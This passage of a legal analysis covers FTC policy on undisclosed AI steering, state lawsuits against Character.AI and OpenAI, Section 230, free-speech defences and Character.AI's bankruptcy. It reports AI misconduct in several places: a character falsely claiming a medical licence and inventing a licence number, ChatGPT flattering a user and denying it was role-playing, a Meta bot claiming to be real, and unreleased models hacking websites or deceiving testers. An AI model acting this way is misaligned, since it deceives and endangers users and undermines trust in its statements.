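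Sayyed questions more forcefully whether the implied promise exists. Under the 1983 policy, if an implied claim is not reasonably clear from an advertisement, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey. The FTC has instead inferred a single industry-wide promise from several companies' slogans. Sayyed regards phrases like "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody takes literally. He also thinks the 90% figure proves less than the FTC suggests. It indicates that people rely on AI answers, but they might do so while fully expecting the developer to balance accuracy with safety, legality and tone.

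The FTC could reply that a policy statement is not a lawsuit, and that it would gather evidence about a particular company before suing. It could also say that some implied claims are obvious. People who ask a chatbot for the population of France presumably expect the developer to aim for a correct answer, and few judges would require a survey to prove it. This second argument is strong for plain factual questions but weakens as questions become more political, and the FTC has concentrated on political questions.

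An older FTC decision, *International Harvester* (1984), creates a further difficulty. It concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied it was reasonably safe, but the Commission refused to treat complete silence as deception, because that would extend the concept almost without limit. It found the practice unfair instead. Moriarty thinks the FTC now comes close to the theory it rejected then. The agency can answer that AI companies have not been silent, since they advertise their systems' intelligence and reliability. That distinction is fair if the case depends on the advertising, but not if it depends on what the FTC calls the "inherent value proposition" of AI.

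Sayyed's other main objection is that the FTC applies its principle selectively. An undisclosed safety restriction and an undisclosed concern for equity both keep a user from getting the answer she wanted, but the FTC would exempt certain safety restrictions and pursue the concern for equity, without evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. Refusals are usually visible, and a user who reads "I can't help with that" knows that something has overridden her request and can look elsewhere, whereas a slanted answer looks complete. This justifies treating open refusals differently, but not silent restrictions that make an answer worse. It also doesn't explain why the examples of steering are all on one side. Sayyed's proposed rule, that any undisclosed objective counts if it defeats a proven and important expectation, is better than the FTC's version.

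### State laws and preemption

The executive order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which originally required companies to take measures against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the act, but the FTC believes the new version raises similar concerns. It reasons that a developer facing liability for discriminatory results might quietly change its model's outputs, and so deceive customers who wanted the most accurate prediction.

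The privacy and civil liberties group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive. It accuses the FTC of discouraging compliance with such laws by threatening to sue companies, and maintains that only Congress can override state AI laws. It adds that many of these laws require companies to tell consumers about AI, and that companies that ignore them are more likely to deceive people.

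The FTC has a reasonable answer on deception. It claims only that complying with state law does not excuse misleading customers, not that compliance is itself deceptive. Both ICLE and Sayyed accept a version of that point. A company that changes its product to comply with Colorado law but advertises it as unchanged is still advertising falsely.

The objectors have much the stronger argument on preemption. Courts find a conflict between federal and state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to rank prospective tenants by how likely they are to pay the rent, and the developer adjusts the rankings to satisfy Colorado's discrimination rules and clearly tells the landlord so. The developer has complied with the state law without deceiving the landlord. The FTC itself says that disclosure can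 prevent deception, so it is hard to see where the two laws conflict.

The remaining argument is obstacle preemption, for which Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might say that state laws push developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully, making deception more likely. This is probably the best case for preemption, and it has some force because a developer may not be able to describe in a sentence how an adjustment affects thousands of different answers. Arnold & Porter are also unsure whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would satisfy the FTC. But the difficulty of drafting a notice is a weak reason to strike down a state's civil rights protections. Sayyed points out that courts presume against preemption in consumer protection and give little weight to an agency's opinion on preemption that has not gone through formal rulemaking.

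The FTC may not fully believe the argument either. Moriarty notes that the agency avoids calling any particular state law preempted, and says only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation. As Virginia's solicitor general, Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine".

### The demands for documents and testimony

The FTC is also investigating AI companies directly. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests.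 An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, whose report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to that summer.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It also sent demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

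A demand for documents is not an accusation, and neither company is known to have faced an FTC complaint as a result. The request for marketing materials suggests what a complaint might be based on. A model that deceives its testers has not misled a customer, so the incident alone would be a poor basis for a deception case. But if the company was telling customers at the time that its safeguards reliably prevented such behaviour, the FTC could compare that claim with the incident reports, much as it compared Workado's claim of 98% with the test result of 53%. Because the claim would be express, the FTC would not need the theory of implied promises.

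In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they made money from them, and what they told users and parents about the risks. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. There is no clear sign that it has published findings or sued anyone because of the answers. Sayyed suggests using the same power to find out what AI companies promise, what their users expect, and whether secret steering happens. He notes that the FTC's main evidence that developers are distorting facts is currently one news report about an employee's remarks.

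## Character.AI and chatbots that claimed to be licensed professionals

Character Technologies, one of the seven companies the FTC questioned about companion chatbots, runs Character.AI, where people talk to characters played by a language model. Users have created more than 18 million of these characters, and some present themselves as doctors or therapists. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence.

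### The conversation with "Emilie"

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. According to the petition, he chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, and the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave licence number PS306189,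 which the Department alleges is not a valid number for practising medicine in the state.

Emilie had about 45,500 interactions with users by mid-April, and the Department does not allege that the character claimed a licence in any interaction except the investigator's. The investigator's question also invited a yes, which a model playing a doctor, or one that tends to agree with users, will probably give. But a real patient might well ask the same question, and would have more reason than the investigator to believe the answer.

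### Why Pennsylvania used licensing law

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, for example by using the title of physician. The State Board of Medicine can ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone suffered an injury. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the defendant to stop until the defendant has a licence.

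The investigator was gathering evidence rather than seeking treatment, so he did not rely on Emilie's answers or lose anything. A claim for deceit or negligent misrepresentation would have failed for that reason alone. A regulator suing under consumer law would not have had to prove reliance or loss either, so the choice of statute needs further explanation.

The administration probably sued under Pennsylvania's licensing laws rather than its consumer statute partly because of who enforces each. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, and district attorneys enforce the consumer statute. The Department of State and its medical board, which are part of the governor's administration, enforce the licensing laws. In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Alleging AI Chatbot Unlawfully Presented Itself as Licensed*, the administration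 describes the case as the first enforcement action from the Department's own investigation of companion bots.

Under consumer law, a court would ask how a reasonable user would understand the whole page, including any notice that the characters are fictional. The Medical Practice Act gives the state a legal advantage because the court can start from what the defendant claimed to be, and the state does not have to show that the claim was material or that an ordinary user would have believed it.

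The Act is difficult to apply here because it covers a "person", which a chatbot is not, and Character Technologies never described itself as a doctor. The Department alleges that the company practises medicine "by allowing" a character to hold itself out as licensed, and the state's position is that the Act covers any individual or entity. A court could treat Emilie's words as the company's, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. However, that chatbot was explaining the airline's own fares, whereas nobody who talks to Emilie thinks that Character Technologies is a doctor. The state may do better with the ban on purporting to practise medicine. A clinic that had an actor ask patients about symptoms and offer assessments would be purporting to practise, even if the clinic claimed no medical degree.

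Licensing law also offers limited remedies and may not reach many chatbots. The Department asks only for an order to stop, so a win would bring no refunds to users who paid $9.99 a month for the premium service. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* that Emilie is close to the ideal case for this kind of enforcement, and so is likely to be unusual. Developers already have strong incentives to stop their models from claiming licences. Without such a claim, a medical board would have to prove that the conversation itself was medical practice, which is especially hard in mental health because treatment often consists of talking.

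They are right that the case will not decide when a chatbot's advice becomes treatment. It is still a useful case about deception, because a false claim to be licensed may persuade a patient to trust the advice. The Department does not allege that Emilie's advice was clinically wrong, and the Act does not require it to.

### Kentucky's consumer-law suit

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company presented the service as safe and suitable for minors although its age checks and content filters were ineffective or easy to avoid. It also alleges that the company failed to disclose that characters might assure children they were real, and that labels such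 as "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" were misleading.

| | Pennsylvania | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Department of State, for the State Board of Medicine | Attorney general |
| Law | Medical Practice Act | Consumer protection, data privacy and unjust enrichment |
| Main allegation | A character held itself out as a licensed doctor | The company misled parents and minors about safety |
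| Is the likely effect on users part of the case? | Not expressly | Yes |
| Remedies sought | An order to stop | Permanent injunction, civil penalties and surrender of profits |

Any assurance to parents that the service was safe would have come from people at the company, so much of Kentucky's case does not depend on who is responsible for a chatbot's words. Kentucky can also challenge omissions and the service's overall design, which would be hard to do through the Pennsylvania petition.

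In return, Kentucky has more to prove, because a court will have to consider what parents and children understood from the company's statements and warnings. To obtain civil penalties, which the state's statute caps at $2,000 per violation, Kentucky must also show that the violation was wilful. Warnings from regulators may help prove this. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter would be good evidence that the company knew about those risks from then on, but weaker evidence that it knew about invented medical licences.

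### Fiction and characters that users create

Character Technologies declined to comment on the Pennsylvania suit. *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026) quotes the company's general position that everything the characters say "should be treated as fiction". The company also says its disclaimers tell users that the characters are not real people and not to rely on them for professional advice.

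Fiction is a serious defence on a service built for role-play. An actor who plays a surgeon on television does not practise medicine, and a user who asks a character to play a doctor in a hospital drama knows the licence is part of the story. The Emilie conversation is harder for the company to defend because the investigator described his own symptoms, asked about a licence in his state and received a specific number. A television viewer cannot describe symptoms to the actor and ask whether medication would help. Users also cannot work out from a general notice about fiction which parts of such a conversation to disbelieve.

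The company can also point out that users create the characters. The Department does not identify who created Emilie, but if it was a user, that person probably chose the name and wrote the description. The creator is much less likely to have written the answer about Pennsylvania, let alone the licence number, and the model presumably generated both in response to the investigator's questions. The company therefore has a fair argument about the label "Doctor of psychiatry" but a weak one about the false licence.

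The company could have done something even about the label. The investigator found many of these characters by typing one word into the site's own search box, and the company could have run the same search.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It generally overrides inconsistent state law, so it could in principle defeat both states' suits. But it does not cover information that the website helped to create, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

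The website in *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008) required people looking for a flatmate to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, then used the answers to match them. A federal appeals court held that section 230 did not protect this part of the site, because the company had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. Section 230 did protect the blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. Emilie's description resembles the text in that box, but the licence number does not, because the company's own model wrote it.

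The company could reply that its model only continues a story that a user began. This argument has some force if the creator told the character to claim a Pennsylvania licence, but very little if the creator only described a psychiatrist and the model added the claim. The Supreme Court has not decided the point, but at oral argument in *Gonzalez v Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and is not protected. That view fits the wording of the statute.

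### Free speech and *Garcia v Character Technologies*

The First Amendment defence is hard to combine with section 230, because the company would be claiming the output as its own protected expression while also arguing that it is someone else's. In *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), an appeals court ruled against TikTok on this point, reasoning that section 230 does not protect a platform's recommendations if they are its own expression. Character Technologies can partly avoid the problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech instead of its own right to speak. It did so in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, where its motion to dismiss did not raise section 230.

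Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company's characters had drawn him into a harmful relationship and had posed as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist. The company compared the characters' words to songs, films and games, which courts have often held to be protected speech even when families blamed them for a death.

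In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. She also refused to dismiss the claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. She did not decide whether the characters had deceived anyone, because a judge assumes at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true.

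The judge held only that the company had not yet shown that chatbot output is speech, though reports sometimes say she decided it is not. She could have changed her mind on a fuller record, but Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 before she had to revisit the question. There was no trial, no appeals court considered her reasoning, and her order does not bind the courts in Pennsylvania or Kentucky.

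Pennsylvania might win even if the chatbot's output is speech. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make it a crime simply to lie about receiving a military medal. But the leading opinion distinguished such lies from fraud and from impersonating a government official, and falsely claiming to hold a medical licence is much closer to fraud or impersonation. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech.

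An order barring characters from claiming to hold real licences would still let users discuss depression with them, and the company could check for such claims automatically. In its petition, the Department asks more broadly for an end to the "unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". If a court applied those words to every supportive conversation about sadness, the company would have a much stronger First Amendment defence.

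Neither state's suit appears to have reached a final judgment before the company ran out of money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in October the states were still describing "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues."

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case reserving their right to challenge a sale, though the notice was not a lawsuit or a formal objection. One of their concerns was that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily and a buyer could reverse the restrictions, according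 to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Bankruptcy stops most lawsuits against a company, including those brought by injured users, but a government can generally continue a case that enforces its regulatory laws. Pennsylvania can therefore seek its injunction, and the company must obey state law while it operates the service. Kentucky can ask a court to set a penalty, but to collect it, the state must file a claim in the bankruptcy as other creditors do. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties that do not compensate anyone for a loss are paid only after ordinary debts.

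Users who want refunds are also in a weak position. Bankruptcy law gives some priority to consumers who paid in advance for a service they never received, up to a limit of a few thousand dollars each. A subscriber who received the service but says a chatbot misled her by claiming to be a doctor would probably be an ordinary unsecured creditor, with a claim of perhaps $9.99 a month.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale may not raise enough money for its creditors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, brand and models, with an offer worth over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports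 that only $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs offer is cash and that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The two bids thus bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before bankruptcy costs.

The states also objected to how the company ran the sale. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports their argument that a rival to Disney had to offer at least $21.7 million, although anything above about $15.2 million would have left creditors better off. The lower figure is the $14.5 million of new money in Disney's bid plus its $700,000 break-up fee. It excludes $5.5 million that Disney had already paid and the company would keep whoever won. The states also opposed having the court endorse legal releases that the company had given Disney and its own former chief executive before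 the bankruptcy. Such releases matter to creditors because a bankrupt company's claims against its executives can bring in money. The judge indicated that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026).

An injunction is more likely than a fine to survive bankruptcy, but after a sale it may bind only the old company, which no longer runs the chatbot. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the extent that the law allows. A buyer on those terms would generally not owe penalties for what Emilie told people in 2026. If Emilie still claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence after the sale, the state could sue the new owner for its own breach, but it might have to start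 a new case.

For this reason, the states wanted conditions in the sale itself. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of their nine conditions in the company's standard contract for buyers. Under the contract, a buyer also could not cite attorneys general's investigations as a material adverse effect. On 24 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, objecting that the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts would change hands without safeguards (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)). The company replies that no under-18s' accounts will transfer, and that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards. The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and could still include such conditions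 in his order.

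## The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 9 December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The companies included Character Technologies and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Within a year, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, mainly under their consumer protection laws. Parts of these suits are ordinary complaints about advertising, while other parts treat the way ChatGPT talks to people as a deceptive or unfair practice in itself.

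### The attorneys general's letter

The letter describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users or feeding their anger. It defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. The second definition does not depend on the company's intent, and it is broad enough to cover both a wrong date in a history answer and a chatbot's claim to be alive.

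The attorneys general partly blamed training that uses people's ratings of answers. They accepted that such training can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer", but still thought companies might be breaking the law by allowing these outputs to become widespread.

The attorneys general made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. One was a permanent warning on the screen where users type, which is roughly what Italy's competition authority obtained. The attorneys general also wanted companies to keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, publish figures on complaints about sycophancy, and recall a model if they could not stop its dangerous outputs. They also asked companies to directly notify users who had received a harmful output, which, unlike a warning banner, would help someone who already believed a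 false answer.

The letter was not binding. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the letter and "shares their concerns", while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment.

A coalition of 42 states then began investigating OpenAI. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on the coalition's behalf on 12 June 2026. The states wanted records on OpenAI's advertising, how it keeps users engaged, and sycophancy. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

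### Florida's complaint

Florida, whose attorney general had signed the letter, sued first. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The most relevant here are fraud and three counts under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which cover deceptive, unfair and unconscionable conduct.

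Florida's definition of deception closely follows the FTC's. The complaint runs several theories together, and they require different proof.

| Theory | What was allegedly misleading or unfair | Must Florida prove what OpenAI knew? |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising | OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is safe and capable | Not for an injunction |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI's silence about known dangers | Not for an injunction, though Florida alleges knowledge |
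| Unfair design | Features that promote agreement and long conversations | Not for an injunction |
| Human-like language | ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language | Not for an injunction |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI's claims about teenagers' safety | Yes, for liability itself |

### Safety and reliability as advertised

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and its description of safety as "core to our mission". It also alleges that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

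People at OpenAI wrote or approved these claims, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a company is responsible for words that its software invented. Proving the claims false is harder. Florida has no advertised and tested accuracy rates to compare, as the FTC did in Workado's case, and a court may well treat the line about experts as vague praise.

Florida cites a study by public broadcasters for the claim that chatbots misrepresent the news about 45% of the time. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it appears, because the figure covers four AI assistants and includes poor sourcing. About 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, which is still a lot for a product whose maker promotes it for research.

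Florida also cites a medical study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which it says shows that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. But when the researchers gave the models the full details of the test cases, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of them. Members of the public who consulted the same models named one in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used other sources. These results undermine the allegation that the models lack medical knowledge. They may still help Florida more than its own description of the study does, because consumer law looks at how a product's advertising affects ordinary users, and the users in this study gained little from the models.

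The claim about teenagers has a similar gap. OpenAI can point out that "helps keep teens safe" is a weaker claim than Florida's paraphrase, "is safe for teens". A court would consider the overall impression on a parent, who might not notice the difference. The truth of the claim also depends on the models and protections that teenagers had when OpenAI made it, but Florida alleges that most of the users whose deaths or delusions it describes in detail used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

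### Sycophancy and the failure to warn

ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, that he was on the edge of a great mathematical discovery. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory fully, and that he bought one immediately. When he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it replied that it was not and that he was "not hallucinating this". Weeks later he learned the discovery was worthless. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

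This resembles an ordinary misrepresentation, in which a false statement leads a customer to buy something. Brooks would still struggle to prove deceit, because probably no one at OpenAI knew of the conversation at the time. A state suing over the whole practice does not have that problem.

Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users because agreement prolongs conversations, which produces training data and sells subscriptions. OpenAI has described the worst episode of this behavior as a mistake. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update, calling the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can choose to reward answers that users approve of without wanting the flattery that results.

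The unfairness claim does not require a court to choose between them, because it depends on how the design affects users. Florida has a good case that users could not reasonably avoid the harm, since a user cannot tell from one encouraging answer that the model encourages nearly everyone. OpenAI has a better argument about benefits. It replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after many users objected. Those objections show that users liked the model, but they are poor evidence that its flattery was good for them.

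Florida also relies on the *Washington Post*'s finding that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations. Users had chosen to share these conversations, and the ratio means little without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. A better test would present the same false claim to the model twice, once as the user's own opinion and once as a stranger's, and compare how often it agrees.

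Sycophancy could also be deceptive if OpenAI did not disclose it. If Florida can prove that OpenAI prioritized long conversations over truth, its case would fit the FTC's proposed policy on undisclosed steering. Florida courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of federal law, but a proposal is less persuasive than a settled rule. OpenAI could also cite the proposal's footnote on hallucinations in its defense.

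OpenAI will presumably point to its warnings. A notice that ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters' defamation claim in Georgia. But that notice warned users about wrong facts, not that the model tends to confirm what they already believe. Someone in Brooks's position might respond to the notice by asking ChatGPT whether it was sure, which is more or less what Brooks did.

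Florida argues that OpenAI knew of other dangers, quoting the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The report is good evidence of knowledge, but it also makes the allegation of concealment less convincing, because OpenAI published it. Publication probably would not count as an adequate warning, since few parents read technical reports.

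### Whether "I" is a false statement

The most novel allegation is that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through the chatbot's "first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". Under this theory, the chatbot's output is itself the misleading statement, even when every fact in it is correct.

One part of this would be unusually easy to prove, because ChatGPT uses "I" with nearly everyone. The state would not have to search the logs for examples, as it would for an invented refund policy. It could show the court what users typically saw, as with Trivago's green offer, and argue only about what that meant to them.

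The difficulty is that a program's use of "I" barely implies that it is human. An automated telephone line can say "I didn't catch that" without convincing many callers that a person is listening. People who open ChatGPT know it is software, and Florida does not allege that OpenAI advertised it as human.

Florida answers that young users may not fully understand the difference between a person and a machine, and that other users may think they are talking to a machine that is really aware. The first answer is reasonable. If OpenAI directs advertising at families, a court following the FTC's approach could ask how an ordinary 14-year-old would understand a chatbot that calls itself a friend. The second answer requires a court to find that the machine is not aware, which most judges would prefer to avoid. They could avoid it by considering only the chatbot's claims to have human feelings and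 a human life.

To show how convincing ChatGPT is, Florida cites an experiment in which participants chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a person, then judged which was human. They chose the model more often than the person. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of person, and without that instruction participants chose it well under half the time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass for human when someone asks it to, but it only weakly supports the idea that ordinary ChatGPT users think they are talking to a person.

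The theory is much stronger where a chatbot makes an explicit claim. The letter from the Attorneys General cites a Meta chatbot that told a retired man "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing", after which he set out to meet it. That is a false statement of fact, and it plainly affected what he did. A phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" falls in between. It could mislead a lonely person over many months, but most readers would take it as politeness.

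Florida would also have to show that the language affects what consumers decide. The state alleges that users share more personal information and buy more expensive subscriptions because ChatGPT seems to care about them. An experiment comparing the usual ChatGPT with a plainer version would test this directly.

As a remedy, a court order barring ChatGPT from claiming to be human or to have human feelings would be fairly easy to write and check. Barring it from using the word "I" would make the product worse for people who were never confused, and would invite the free-speech defence that Character.AI raised in *Garcia*.

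### The fraud count

Florida's fraud count names the OpenAI companies but not Altman. It is based on OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was not safe for them.

The second half of that phrase would not be enough under *Derry v Peek*. Florida's courts have been less consistent. The state's Supreme Court listed knowledge of falsity as an element of fraud in *Butler v Yusem* (2010), but in *Joiner v McCullers* (1947) it had accepted that a speaker could be liable if he should have known his statement was false. A court that followed *Joiner* would make fraud much like negligent misrepresentation. It might let the count proceed on that basis, but a jury would probably want evidence of dishonesty.

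Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of months to launch it a day before a Google product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also quotes an employee who admitted, "We basically failed at the process," and Jan Leike, who led a safety team and wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

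These allegations are serious, but they mainly concern one launch. Florida would need to know who approved the claim about teenagers and what those people believed at the time. The many paragraphs on Altman's disputes with his former colleagues and board members help Florida's case even less, because Altman could have misled his board and still believed that his product was safe for teenagers.

Florida does have one advantage over the deceived supplier or airline passenger, because OpenAI made a general claim about ChatGPT. Florida could show that the claim was dishonest by proving that the people who approved it knew ChatGPT regularly gave teenagers dangerous answers, even if they did not know about any particular conversation.

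The state must also prove that somebody relied on the claim and was harmed as a result. It alleges this about Florida consumers in general. Testimony from a parent who saw the post and then let a child use ChatGPT would be far more convincing.

### What counts as a wilful violation

Florida can seek an injunction under its consumer statute without proving fault, but for a civil penalty it must prove that the violation was wilful. The statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known that [its] conduct was unfair or deceptive", so the term covers careless conduct as well as deliberate conduct.

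The penalty rule therefore requires a form of fault that the definition of deception does not. If an airline carefully tests and monitors its chatbot, but the chatbot still gives a few Florida customers an invented refund policy, the answers may well be deceptive, and a court could order the airline to correct them. But the court would have little reason to impose a penalty unless the airline had seen earlier errors of the same kind and ignored them.

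This form of fault is easier to prove against a company than fraud is. The court can ask what a reasonable company with OpenAI's information would have realised, so it does not need to find one employee who knew everything.

The result would vary between Florida's theories. If an advertisement was false, the staff who approved it could probably have found out. On sycophancy, OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update shows that it understood the problem by the spring of 2025, and a court could reasonably expect more of it after that. OpenAI's best defence is on human-like language, because the test is whether it should have known that its conduct was deceptive, and no settled rule treated a chatbot's use of "I" as deceptive. In their December 2025 letter, prosecutors classed human-like outputs as "delusional" and warned that companies might be liable for them. The letter weakens this defence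 for later conversations, though it is only the prosecutors' opinion of the law.

Two other provisions of the Florida statute could limit what the state recovers. The first caps recovery under the section on the state's remedies at the company's unjust gain if the violation was a genuine error that occurred despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. This cap might apply to an occasional hallucination, but it would be hard to apply to a conversational style that OpenAI trained into the model. The second excludes claims for personal injury or death from the statute. Florida can still use the deaths in its complaint as evidence of danger, but it probably needs its negligence and product liability counts to recover damages for them.

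### Eight coordinated suits and California

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states all allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it, misled consumers about its safety, and failed to disclose known risks. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, a remedy with no obvious connection to deceiving consumers.

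Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said the attorneys general filed separately so that each could use their own state's consumer law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's Mike Hilgers added that he wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm Nebraskans had suffered. OpenAI must therefore defend similar conduct under eight statutes, and could win in one state and lose in another.

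Arizona's suit, announced the same day in the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, separates its legal theories more clearly than Florida's does. One count alleges that OpenAI deceived users by omission because it did not tell them about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Another alleges that giving people inaccurate professional advice is unfair.

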